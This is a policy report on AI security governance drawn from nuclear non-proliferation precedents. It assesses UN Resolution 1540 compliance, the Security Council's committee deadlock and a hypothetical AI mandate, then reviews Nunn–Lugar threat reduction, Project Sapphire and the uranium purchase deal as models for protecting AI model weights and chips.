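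The Committee also asks each government to name a point of contact, an official who can answer its questions, and 157 have done so. The Committee can send people to look at a country's controls only if the government invites them, and a government with something to hide has little reason to invite them.

Even an accurate matrix mostly shows what is on paper. It can show that a country has an export-control law, but not how many licences officials refused last year or how many containers customs officers opened. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, officials repeatedly said that a system could no longer be judged by its licensing procedures and control lists alone, and that how well people apply them matters just as much. American export controls would fill many fields of the matrix, yet prosecutors allege that smugglers got about $3.5 billion of AI hardware past them.

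### What the 2022 review found

The 2022 review paper on the resolution found that 61 of the 185 reporting states had reported only once. The number of measures on record had risen by about 6 per cent since 2016. It also compared the measures that states had taken with all those they could have taken:

| Duty | Share of possible measures on record in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors (paragraph 1) | 79% |
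| Prohibit their activities by law (paragraph 2) | 77% |
| Border and export controls (paragraph 3(c) and (d)) | 51% |
| Accounting and physical protection (paragraph 3(a) and (b)) | 40% |

These figures are shares of measures, not of states, so the 40 per cent could mean that every state has taken two-fifths of the measures, or that two-fifths of states have taken all of them and the rest none. The average also counts every state equally, although a gap matters far more in a country with tonnes of plutonium than in one with none.

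The obvious explanation for the pattern is that controls take more resources than prohibitions. A prohibition takes one act of parliament, and a government can copy the wording from a neighbour. Many governments had to pass some of these laws anyway under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Controls need trained staff for years, including customs officers who can tell a controlled valve from an ordinary one. They also involve many more parts of the government. Costa Rica's April 2026 workshop on its plan for carrying out the resolution drew more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions.

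The figures for each type of weapon do not fit well with another possible explanation, that many states have nothing to guard. States had 61 per cent of the possible measures for nuclear weapons, 58 per cent for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for biological weapons. A country without nuclear plants has little use for rules on accounting for plutonium, and few countries have fissile material. But hospitals and laboratories handle dangerous pathogens almost everywhere, so the score is lowest where the need is most widespread.

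The nuclear and chemical treaties have inspectorates that regularly ask governments about their controls. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, which may partly explain its lower score. If so, that is a bad sign for AI, which has no inspectorate either. But the score may also be lower because pathogens are harder to regulate than plutonium, and the gap is only about ten points.

Progress has been slow. If the figure for accounting and physical protection grew by 6 per cent every six years, it would take about 70 years to rise from 40 per cent to the 79 per cent recorded for paragraph 1. This is a rough estimate, because the 6 per cent is an average across all the measures.

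The figures cannot show how much of this the resolution caused. Other treaties require some of the same laws, and some states would have tightened their controls after 2001 anyway. A fairer test would compare similar countries before and after 2004, or look at duties that only Resolution 1540 imposes.

### Help for states that ask

Many states need help to meet the requirements of paragraph 3. The Committee receives their requests and tries to find a government or organisation willing to help. Under its 2026 programme, it discusses its reports on assistance every six months. In February 2026, the Organization of American States held a meeting in Washington that covered the requests still pending from Latin America and the Caribbean.

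The help is small compared with the task. Just over 20 officials from nine countries attended a four-day course in India that month. A December 2025 course in Panama for Latin American and Caribbean points of contact was the first in the region since 2016. The UN's online course on the resolution has had nearly 2,000 users since 2019, about ten per member state, and some were students or members of the public.

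Individual donors pay for much of this. Germany funded the Costa Rican workshop, and Spain funded the latest update of the online course. UNODA describes the search for money as "increasingly constrained and competitive". It has asked the Global Partnership to support a project for small island states and an AI tool that would help officials identify controlled goods.

### A committee without a chair

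The Committee has had trouble doing even its routine work. Like the Council's other committees, it is normally chaired by an ambassador from one of the Council's ten elected members. In 2025 the Council did not agree on the chairs until 29 May. In 2026 it had still not agreed on 19 August. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports a joint statement from that day in which the elected members and the five countries due to join them called the delay the longest in the Council's history.

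The dispute over committee chairs is unrelated to Resolution 1540. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that members treat the list of chairs as a package, so an argument about one committee holds up all of them. The United States first objected to Colombia's bid to chair the committee on Haiti, apparently because of tension between the two presidents, and Colombia withdrew the bid in December 2025.

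A harder disagreement then arose over Iran. Western members hold that UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in 2025 and that the committee overseeing them needs a chair. China and Russia say the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025 and refuse any list that includes that committee. Colombia suggested appointing the Iran chair separately. The United States, Britain and France agreed, but China and Russia apparently did not, because the plan required the Iran committee to meet.

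Meanwhile, the country holding the Council's monthly presidency does the urgent work of every committee. The United States held the presidency in March 2026 and gave the annual briefing on Resolution 1540. Presidents do little beyond the urgent work, because the workload is heavy and some members apparently think that running the committees normally would reduce the pressure to settle the dispute.

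The Committee also failed to agree on a work programme in 2025, despite going through six drafts. In 2026 Britain, its vice-chair since 2011, wrote a single draft, which the Committee adopted with minor changes. Laura Navalta, the British diplomat who worked on it, told UNODA that the text deliberately avoided areas that could cause disagreement. This got the Committee working again, but a committee that reaches agreement by avoiding contested subjects is unlikely to take up AI.

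### How free should the experts be?

The Group of Experts, which does much of the Committee's practical work, should have nine members. In March 2026 it had six, and the Committee was still considering who should fill the other three places.

Members also disagree about how much the experts should be able to do without the Committee's approval. At present the Committee must approve each of their proposals, and any one of its fifteen members can block a proposal by objecting. The United States wants looser oversight, and complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia wants the experts to work under the Committee's strict direction, and says that others are trying to stretch their mandate.

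Russia's position has some basis in the terms agreed in 2004, which left each government to choose its own laws. Experts who graded those laws would change the terms. But experts can attend a regional meeting without grading anyone, and their absence most hurts the states that wanted advice.

By December 2027, the Committee is due to finish a full review of how states are carrying out the resolution. It adopted a paper on procedure in December 2025 and asked states to send updates for their matrices by the end of May 2026. Britain plans to redo its matrix completely, which suggests that even a country at the centre of the Committee's work has let its entries go out of date. Staff cuts at the UN have slowed translation.

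AI may come up in the review. On 29 June 2026 the UN staff who support the Committee joined a symposium at the University of Warwick on how AI, transfers of know-how and technology rented as a service affect the resolution. The Committee could turn such discussions into guidance, as it recently did for export controls, although it took more than twenty years to publish that guide, its first voluntary technical one.

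### An AI mandate, clause by clause

The Security Council could adopt a resolution on AI and non-state actors that is modeled on Resolution 1540 but leaves lawful AI companies and published models alone. States' compliance with Resolution 1540 gives some idea of which clauses of the AI resolution they would carry out.

| Possible clause | Record of the closest duty in Resolution 1540 | Likely result |
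|---|---|---|
| No state helps non-state actors to steal weights or to use AI in mass-casualty attacks | 79% | Nearly all states accept it, and few have to change anything |
| Each state makes it a crime to steal weights, knowingly trade stolen ones or attempt such an attack | 77% | Most states pass or already have such laws |
| Each state controls exports, transit and brokering of advanced chips and unreleased weights | 51% | About half the measures, mainly in states that already license exports |
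| Developers and data centres account for and secure weights and chips | 40% | Little outside the countries with leading developers |
| Companies that rent out chips verify who their customers are | No close equivalent | Slow, because host countries compete for the business |
| Each state reports to a committee | 185 of 193 states have reported | Nearly every state reports once, and many never update |

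The percentages show how far states had complied eighteen years after the Council adopted Resolution 1540. Compliance with an AI mandate would likely be lower for a long time after adoption, but the controls would be needed in less than eighteen years.

States would probably score highest on criminal law, and those scores would be the least informative. Most countries already punish computer break-ins and the theft of trade secrets, so they could cite those laws in their first report and fill the relevant fields without changing anything. The laws would help prosecute a thief after a theft, but a high score would be weak evidence that the weights were hard to steal.

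Securing weights might go better than the 40 per cent suggests. Nobody makes money by guarding old stocks of plutonium, whereas a developer has spent a fortune on its weights and does not want competitors to have them. The companies with the most valuable weights are also in countries that can afford inspectors. But a developer would bear only part of the harm from a biological attack carried out with its stolen model, so it may settle for less security than is needed to keep out terrorists.

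Customer checks have the weakest prospects. A country that has just persuaded a cloud company to build a data centre will not want to impose rules on it that other countries do not have. A binding resolution could help by imposing the same rule on every country, so that no host gained by being lax. But it would work only if hosts believed that the others were enforcing it, and the matrix does not measure enforcement.

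Instead of a list of laws, an AI committee could ask governments to report how many servers their inspectors opened and how many chips were missing, how many licences they refused, and how often hackers hired to test security reached the systems that hold model weights. Governments would find it harder to meet this requirement by copying another country's laws. The numbers can still mislead, because a country may find no missing chips if it did not look, so the committee would also need to know how many checks each result was based on.

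The technical terms would also need frequent revision. Epoch AI put the average lag between closed and open-weight models at about four months in early 2026, and a five-year review cycle is fifteen times as long. Only another Council vote could change a threshold for dangerous models written into the resolution. If a committee set the threshold instead, under the rules that govern the 1540 experts, any of its fifteen members could block an update. A simple majority vote would avoid that, but the permanent members would probably not accept rules for their own companies that they could not block.

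### Does it matter if most countries do little?

Uneven compliance arguably matters much less for AI, because few countries make leading chips or train leading models. If five countries held all the model weights worth stealing and guarded them perfectly, the weights would be safe even if no other state complied, although a matrix of 193 states would show only about 3 per cent compliance. If the other 188 complied and those five did not, the matrix would show 97 per cent compliance, but none of those weights would be protected. An AI mandate should therefore be judged by the share of dangerous items under guard rather than the share of states with a law.

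This argument is largely right for unreleased weights. It is weaker when a company puts copies of a model in data centres abroad to serve customers there, because each of those countries then has a copy to guard. The company could reduce the problem by keeping its most dangerous models in its home country, though service would be somewhat slower for distant customers.

The argument fails for chips, because both smugglers and Chinese companies that rent computing power have relied on countries in Southeast Asia. According to UNODA, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have passed export-control laws. ASEAN includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, four of the five countries where the United States, in its rule of November 2026, considers the risk of diversion high. ASEAN members are drafting a leaders' declaration on trade in sensitive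 goods, which would be a political commitment rather than a law.

Nuclear smuggling worked the same way. Few states could enrich uranium, but A. Q. Khan's network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. A smuggler chooses the route, so if sixteen of twenty possible transit countries have good controls, the smuggler uses one of the other four.

Private carriers might fill some of the gap. The freight company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told the 1540 experts in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN, American and European sanctions lists. A few large carriers able to recognise AI servers from shipping forms could cover routes that customs officers do not. Such screening would still miss new front companies and falsely labelled goods.

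These differences suggest that a country's duties should depend on what it has. Every state would pass the criminal laws. States with more than a certain number of advanced chips, or with a copy of an unreleased model above a certain level of ability, would also have to count and guard them. Ports and airports that handle many servers would need trained customs officers. Donors could then concentrate their money on perhaps twenty or thirty countries instead of paying for short courses across the world.

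A threshold would push business to countries just below it, and a group that needs only eight chips could find them in a country far below any threshold that a government would bother to enforce. Tiers by country would therefore mainly help against large-scale smuggling and the theft of weights.

### Would the Council adopt a mandate?

The Council has often discussed AI but decided little. In September 2025 South Korea convened an open debate at which speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). Developing countries worried about being left behind. In a joint statement on 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised to keep following what AI means for the Council's work, but they took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center reads this caution as a sign that UN members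 disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

One reason for doubt is that the UN has other forums for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every member state has a seat in the Assembly, whereas only fifteen sit on the Security Council. But the Assembly cannot impose duties on states, so neither the panel nor the Dialogue can replace a Chapter VII resolution.

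France brought the question back to the Council on 23 September 2026 with a high-level meeting, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face spoke. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and build a global system for governing AI. It also reports that Britain's foreign secretary said governments must make sure that AI is safe and that its makers are open about it, and that China's ambassador called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security.

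The other two were less willing. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the United States as rejecting international controls on AI. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

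At a later Security Council debate on shipping and new technology, held on 29 October, Latvia's ambassador said the topic was growing in importance (Pavļuta-Deslandes, *Statement at UN SC High-Level Open Debate*, 2026). On 24 November the Council discussed conflict resolution and technology, and China's ambassador said AI could help keep the peace or drive escalation (People's Daily Online, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

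Secretary-General António Guterres was more specific. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, common ways to test them and the safeguards those tests show to be necessary, all under independent oversight. He also warned that AI for choosing military targets is within reach of non-state armed groups. But he proposed working through the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, not a binding order from the Council.

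A narrow resolution on non-state actors might still have a better chance than these speeches suggest. Resolution 1540 leaves each state to write its own laws, which is close to what Russia asked for in September. A duty to keep stolen weights from terrorists would not pause anyone's research, so Kratsios's objection would not apply to it. The Council also adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously only a year after the invasion of Iraq had bitterly divided it.

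Each of the main powers would probably remove something from an AI mandate. The United States would resist an outside standard for its own developers. China, which insisted in 2004 on removing the word "interdict" from the draft of Resolution 1540, would be wary of a clause on chip exports that could lend UN authority to American controls aimed at Chinese companies. The requirements for criminal laws and national reports would be the easiest to keep, but they also demand the least of states and do the least to protect chips or model weights.

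Relations among the major powers have worsened since September. On 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before Guterres's term was due to end, the Security Council had still not agreed on a successor. Guterres called the Council "paralysed" and noted that two permanent members, Russia and the United States, were involved in a war or something close to one (Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026)).

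If the Council adopted an AI mandate, the committee overseeing it would need a chair, and that post would be added to the package of appointments that the dispute over Iran has blocked. Security Council Report suggests letting members who remain on the Council keep their chairs from year to year, or having a vice-chair take over automatically when there is no agreement by 1 January. The resolution creating the mandate could include either rule.

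## Paying for a rival's security: the Nunn–Lugar programme

Resolution 1540 requires states to guard their weapons materials but gives them no money to do it. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, the United States paid to fence in, guard and scrap the weapons of a country that had been its enemy a few months earlier, and attached conditions to the payments.

### The 1991 law

Congress passed the law in November 1991, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. Its text, in *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (U.S. Congress, 1991), lists three dangers: that the weapons might fall under unsafe control as the country broke up, that someone might seize, steal, sell or use them, and that weapons or know-how might leak abroad.

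The president could transfer up to $400 million from the Pentagon's existing budget, but not from funds for training or major equipment repairs. The work was to use American technology and technicians where feasible, so much of the money would go to American companies. The president could also ask the recipients to repay the help in oil or other raw materials.

Before the United States could provide any money, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to spending substantial sums of its own on destroying weapons, avoiding excessive military modernisation, keeping old warhead material out of new warheads, helping Americans verify the destruction, complying with arms control agreements and respecting human rights.

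These conditions, which were meant to protect the work, put much of the programme on hold in 2002, when the administration could not certify Russia's commitment to its arms control agreements. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations*, Nunn quoted Lugar's list of what was waiting: submarines in the Arctic, missiles with ten warheads each in Siberia, and two million chemical rounds. Nunn argued that suspending work that protected Americans gave the United States no leverage over Russia. Congress repealed the conditions in a 2007 act, according to the amended text of its *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991).

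### Liability, taxes and access

The programme started slowly. In July 1992 Congress's audit office found that most of the $400 million was not yet tied to specific projects, and that a lack of money was not the problem (GAO, *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, 1992). The two governments first had to agree on the terms under which Americans could work at Russian military sites.

They set these out in an "umbrella agreement" in 1992. It protected the United States and its contractors from liability, since an accident while draining toxic fuel from a missile could have led to ruinous claims. It exempted the aid from tax, so Russia could not charge customs duty on a donated crane. It also gave Americans access to the sites to check that the equipment was there, worked and was used as intended, which the Pentagon's contracting rules require.

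Access to Russian sites caused the most trouble. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia was reluctant for years to disclose how many warhead storage sites needed better security, or to let Americans in to design the improvements. The two sides agreed on limited access in February 2003. After Presidents Bush and Putin decided in 2005 to speed up the work, the Americans finished installing the equipment by the end of 2008, seventeen years after the law passed. Russia never opened many buildings in its nuclear weapons complex, or gave full access to its biological sites.

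### What the money bought

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which runs the Pentagon's part of the programme, kept a running count of weapons. The figures in the first row below run to 31 January 2014, seven months after the umbrella agreement expired. The costs are the sums Congress approved, as compiled by the Congressional Research Service.

| Work | Result | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
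| Taking apart missiles, launchers, bombers and submarines | 7,616 warheads deactivated; 2,531 missiles, 1,187 launchers and silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines eliminated | $2.4 billion |
| Moving warheads safely | Armoured blankets, safer rail cars, emergency vehicles | $0.4 billion |
| Pentagon security work at warhead stores | Fences, alarms and inventory systems | $0.8 billion |
| Storing material from dismantled warheads | A vault at Mayak in the Urals and more than 26,000 containers | $0.5 billion |
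| Energy Department security work, including border detectors and some work outside Russia | New protection at 84 military sites and at many civilian and weapons-complex sites | $6.4 billion |

These rows add up to about $10.5 billion over two decades. Warheads are listed as "deactivated", meaning no longer in active deployment, because Americans could not watch Russia dismantle them.

The count also does not show how many weapons would have survived without American money. Russia had agreed to cut its forces under an arms control treaty, so it would presumably have scrapped some of the missiles anyway, though perhaps more slowly. A sceptic could add that Russia was free to spend the money it saved on scrapping old missiles on building new ones. The programme's influence is clearer in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which agreed to give up all the nuclear weapons on their territory partly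 because the United States promised to help pay for it.

Scrapping missiles did little against terrorists, who could hardly steal one from its silo. Protecting warheads and loose nuclear material mattered more. The Energy Department first made quick fixes to delay a thief, such as hardened doors, locks, fences and barriers at the gates. It then designed a full system for each site, with sensors, a central alarm station and electronic entry controls, and moved material into fewer buildings. The department worked at sites that held considerably more than half of the former Soviet Union's 600 tonnes of weapons-usable material outside warheads.

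Destroying the chemical weapons took longer. The Soviet Union left some 40,000 tons of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States spent about $1 billion on a plant at Shchuchye, near the Kazakh border, to destroy nerve-agent shells. The plant opened in 2009, and international inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stock. The programme also helped Albania eliminate its chemical weapons, and helped destroy Syria's after 2013. The Syrian weapons had to be moved out of the country first because of the civil war.

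### Project Sapphire

The Americans removed the nuclear material from the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, instead of guarding it there. The plant had made fuel for a Soviet submarine project called Alfa, and about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium stayed in the warehouse when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Project Sapphire*, Kassenova (2022) describes a plant close to bankruptcy whose employees had gone months without pay, while would-be nuclear powers were taking an interest in Kazakh sites.

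Kazakhstan was about to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and its government decided to offer the uranium to the United States. In September 1993 the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, met an American diplomat, Andy Weber, in the office of a hunting-equipment company. Mette mentioned uranium but did not say how much there was. That December a messenger handed Weber a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos", enough for about 20 bombs.

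Washington then let a month pass. Kassenova suggests that officials were busy with Ukraine and North Korea, or did not know how to handle an unprecedented request. In February 1994 President Nazarbayev allowed an expert visit, and in March Weber and an engineer, Elwood Gift, saw the uranium and took samples (National Security Archive, 2014). Some American officials wanted Russia to take the material back to spare them the legal and financial trouble. Russia's leaders showed no interest, and its nuclear officials may have forgotten that the uranium existed.

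Three C-5 transport planes brought the equipment and a team of 31 in October. According to DTRA's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, the team found 2,200 kg of metal lumps, oxide pellets, alloy rods and contaminated graphite in 1,032 containers of various shapes and sizes. The technicians worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November, and repacked the material into 448 shipping containers. Bad weather, mechanical faults and outdated forecasts then delayed the planes for several days.

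Trucks carried the uranium to the airport at night over black ice. On 20 and 21 November the planes flew it non-stop to Delaware, refuelling three times in the air, on what were then the longest C-5 flights ever made. From there it went by road to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the plan was to dilute it.

The sources differ slightly on the amount. DTRA gives roughly 600 kg of uranium-235 alone, while NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kg of highly enriched uranium, which would contain a little less uranium-235.

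The State Department paid the plant for the uranium, partly in medical aid for the plant and for a region harmed by Soviet nuclear tests. Kazakhstan also received patrol vehicles, computers and equipment for tracking its remaining nuclear material. Kassenova gives most of the credit to trust between the two governments, which later led Kazakh officials to tell the Americans about other dangerous sites. More than thirty years later, Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the same plant as part of a peace deal, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*.

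### Buying 500 tonnes of bomb uranium

The largest transfer of material was a sale of uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads. Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in October 1991 that the United States buy the uranium and burn it in power stations. The United States and Russia signed an agreement on 18 February 1993 under which Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium over 20 years and sell the result as reactor fuel, for an expected $12 billion.

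Weapons uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, while power station fuel is about 4 to 5 per cent. Russian plants turned the weapons uranium into gas and mixed it with gas made from uranium enriched to only 1.5 per cent. One tonne of weapons uranium contains 900 kg of uranium-235, and 29 tonnes of the weaker uranium contain another 435 kg, so mixing them makes 30 tonnes of fuel at about 4.5 per cent. That fuel would have to be enriched again before it could be used in a bomb.

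The mixing took place in Russia because the exact isotopic composition of Russian weapons uranium was secret. The Americans could still check the process by measuring the flow and the share of uranium-235 in three pipes, two carrying the ingredients in and one carrying the fuel out (Pavlov and Rybachenkov, *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*). In 2008 the agency that runs American nuclear weapons work was making 24 monitoring visits a year to four Russian plants, and Russian experts visited American sites to confirm that the fuel went to peaceful uses (NNSA, 2008).

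These checks could not establish that the uranium came from warheads, because the Americans had no access to the places where Russia dismantled them. Officials often describe the 500 tonnes as 20,000 warheads, a figure that matches the tonnage divided by 25 kg per warhead and is not a count. The uranium's origin matters for disarmament but much less for preventing terrorism, since a thief can use bomb-grade uranium wherever it came from.

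The sale nearly collapsed over prices. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) records five delays in deliveries by 2000. Three occurred because Russia could not sell the natural uranium it received as part of its payment. American and European rules limited how much Russian uranium buyers could use, and the market price had fallen below Russia's minimum. Another delay began when a Swiss company's lawsuit against Russia put the payments at risk of seizure, and President Clinton declared a national emergency to protect them.

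The American buyer, USEC, was also a problem. It was a state company until the government privatised it in 1998, after which it had to make a profit for shareholders while carrying out a security policy. In 1999 it considered resigning as buyer unless the government paid it $200 million. It stayed without the payment, but GAO found that officials still had no plan for replacing it.

In 1999, nationalist members of Russia's parliament called the price robbery and proposed withdrawing from the deal. Rybachenkov, representing the foreign ministry at the hearing, replied that by Western estimates Russia would still have about 700 tonnes of such uranium, and that its nuclear industry needed the dollars. The sales supplied almost 3 per cent of federal revenue that year.

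Russia finished converting the 500 tonnes in 2013, producing more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel. *Megatons to Megawatts*, by USEC's successor Centrus, puts the total value at more than $12 billion, while Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that Russia may have earned up to $17 billion. The fuel generated nearly 10 per cent of American electricity for fifteen years, according to NNSA's *20-Year Partnership Converts 20,000 Russian Nuclear Warheads into Fuel for U.S. Electricity*.

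Taxpayers paid some of the programme's cost, although Centrus says they paid nothing. The Energy Department's *HEU Agreement* notes that in 1998 Congress provided up to $325 million to buy unsold natural uranium. The government had also spent $44 million on monitoring by 2000. Even so, the sale removed about 860 times as much uranium as Project Sapphire, mostly with money from electricity customers.

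### Plants with nothing to process

The best-known failure was a plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that the Pentagon built to turn liquid missile fuel into commercial chemicals. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2002 that the plant had cost about $95 million and had nothing to process, because Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites. The Americans had relied on Russia's assurances, and the contract did not oblige Russia to deliver the fuel. They spent about the same amount preparing a plant at Votkinsk for solid-fuel rocket motors, then abandoned it when the local authorities would not provide the land.

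The dangerous fuel was already gone in the Krasnoyarsk case, so the loss was mainly financial. But the case shows the weakness of paying for a building instead of a result. The uranium purchase avoided this problem because Russia earned nothing until it delivered the uranium.

Some projects stalled over technical choices. The United States and Ukraine could not agree on how to dispose of rocket motors from one type of missile, and in 2006 the Pentagon stopped asking for new money for the work. The disposal plant opened only in 2013. At Mayak, the United States and Russia dropped a planned second wing, and the first wing received no material until July 2006, more than two years after it was certified for use.

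### How the programme in Russia ended

In mid-2012 the United States offered to extend the umbrella agreement on much the same terms as in 1992. By October Russian officials had indicated they would let it lapse. Russia could now pay for most of the work itself. Its officials also thought it unfair that Americans could visit Russian nuclear sites while Russians had no similar access to American ones. Some American analysts thought the complaint reasonable, but the Pentagon's contracting rules allowed little loosening of the checks.

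The agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement replaced it, based on a treaty that European donors had used for clean-up projects in Russia. The new arrangement covered civilian nuclear material, customs controls, research reactors and old submarines. Russia's defence ministry took no part, so joint work on missiles, warheads and chemical weapons stopped. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, members of Congress tried to cut off the remaining money, but Russia acted first, telling the United States in late 2014 that it would accept no more help with securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

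In December 2014 Congress repealed the main sections of the 1991 law and gave the Pentagon standing authority to do threat reduction around the world. The Pentagon still runs the programme in 2026, without Russia. The programme mostly helps partner countries secure pathogens and detect outbreaks, but it also does some border, chemical and nuclear security work. Biological work already made up nearly 60 per cent of its $358.5 million budget request for 2016.

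### Would the same bargain work for AI?

Russia accepted American money because it was poor. China and the companies that hold the most dangerous AI models are not. Some smaller developers and the regulators of some countries that host data centres may be short of money, but they hold few of the weights most worth stealing. A donor would therefore usually have to offer something other than cash. The United States could make permission to buy advanced chips, which nearly everyone in the industry wants, conditional on good security.

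In 1991 the United States was rich and frightened, and Congress passed the Nunn–Lugar legislation about three months after the failed coup in Moscow. Governments are worried about AI, but no comparable event has yet led Congress to pay for security at a rival's laboratories. It would be easier to persuade legislators to protect models made in their own country.

Nunn argued that obtaining material is the hardest step for terrorists and the easiest for governments to stop. His argument depends on the material being a physical stock. If the Ulba plant had held model weights, the Americans could have flown the drives to Tennessee, but they would not have known whether a copy remained in Kazakhstan. And no one could have diluted the weights as Russia diluted uranium.

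Chips are more like uranium, because a government could buy old ones and destroy them. If used chips cost $5,000 each, $400 million would buy 80,000 of them. That is 2 per cent of a world stock of four million, and eight chips are enough to run a copied model. A buy-back would therefore do little against terrorists unless it focused on places with a known smuggling problem.

The last requirement was Russia's consent to visits, which it gave only while it needed American money. An AI programme would risk losing access in the same way if its recipients grew richer or found another supplier of chips. It should therefore leave them with equipment and trained staff that they can sustain on their own, as the Energy Department tried to do in Russia with local training and repair centres.

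### Three possible recipients

Hendrycks and colleagues have China in mind as the recipient when they cite Nunn–Lugar. China is the hardest recipient to help, because it does not need the money and the United States is reluctant to offer it chips. Security help would matter mainly for the models that Chinese developers keep closed.

The nuclear security training centre that the United States helped set up in Beijing is a better precedent than the work in Russia. The Americans offered workshops on good practice and did not ask to enter China's weapons sites. A similar centre for AI could teach how to vet staff, cap outgoing data and test defences. Even that could meet resistance in Washington. For 2012, Congress limited the Pentagon's spending on such centres outside the former Soviet Union to $500,000 until it received a report on their purpose and cost.

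Countries that host AI data centres look more like Kazakhstan in 1994. They want good relations with Washington, and many did not make the dangerous technology they host. But Kazakhstan was glad to be rid of its uranium, whereas these countries compete for data centres. Their governments are more likely to need inspectors, customs officers and laws than locks and guards, which the data centres' owners can usually afford.

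The State Department already gives this kind of help for weapons-related goods. It first helps a country write export-control laws, then set up licensing, then train and equip its enforcers, and finally work with its companies. A 419-point survey scores the results and shows where more money would help. The department asked for $58.7 million for this work worldwide in 2016, which is little compared with the value of the servers that smugglers have allegedly moved through Southeast Asia. Adding AI servers to the training would be cheap, and the survey would give donors a baseline for measuring progress.

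If the aim is to protect model weights, the money may be best spent on private laboratories with weak security. A government can inspect a company on its own territory without negotiating a treaty. It could copy the Energy Department's two phases, starting with quick measures such as caps on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to the weights. It could then add isolated networks and specialised hardware for models that justified the cost.

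The objection is that taxpayers would pay for security that a profitable company should buy itself, and that companies might delay spending if they expected a subsidy. The 1991 law dealt with a similar problem by requiring recipients to invest substantial resources of their own. A government could likewise pay only for protection beyond what the law or the company's own interest already demands, and only after outside testers had tried and failed to reach the model's weights. University groups and start-ups that train a dangerous model on a small budget have a stronger claim to help, although the government could also tell them to keep the model on a better-protected company's servers.

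### When help looks like spying

A country that helps secure a rival's site learns something about what is inside. Russia wanted money to secure its warhead stores but did not want Americans to know where they all were. An AI laboratory would have similar worries, because an outside security team that maps its network also learns where it keeps its model weights and who can access them. A visitor might also learn a training method from a whiteboard.

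Secrets can also leak in the other direction. In Kazakhstan, according to DTRA, American technicians discussed classified matters in their hotel within earshot of foreigners and gave away sensitive details in phone calls home.

The uranium purchase offers a partial solution. Inspectors took only the measurements they needed, at three pipes, and later installed instruments that made regular visits unnecessary. An AI equivalent might be a sealed meter on a data centre's outgoing line that records how much data leaves but not what the data contains. Both sides would have to examine the meter before installing it, because a device from a rival could contain a backdoor into the network. Reciprocal visits might also help, since Russia objected to one-sided access.

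A donor may not want its help to work too well. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, which works only if those projects remain vulnerable. Security that kept American intelligence out of a Chinese laboratory would weaken the American threat. The United States might therefore offer only enough protection to stop criminals and terrorists. Chinese officials would understand why, and would have good reason to suspect that the United States had chosen any equipment it supplied for its weaknesses.

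## Keeping weapons scientists from other employers

The fences and locks that the Nunn–Lugar programme paid for could not stop a Russian weapons designer from taking a job abroad. The Soviet Union had several hundred institutes that developed and made nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) cites an estimate that 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists worked in them in 1991, along with thousands of junior scientists and technicians. State funding for science then fell by 75 per cent in three years, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Nuclear physicists went months without wages, and in 1996 the director of Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories, killed himself, as Gerber recounts in *From Crisis to Transition* (2012).

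Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq, North Korea or a terrorist group would hire former Soviet weapons scientists. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in a memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knows how many went to countries that wanted biological weapons.

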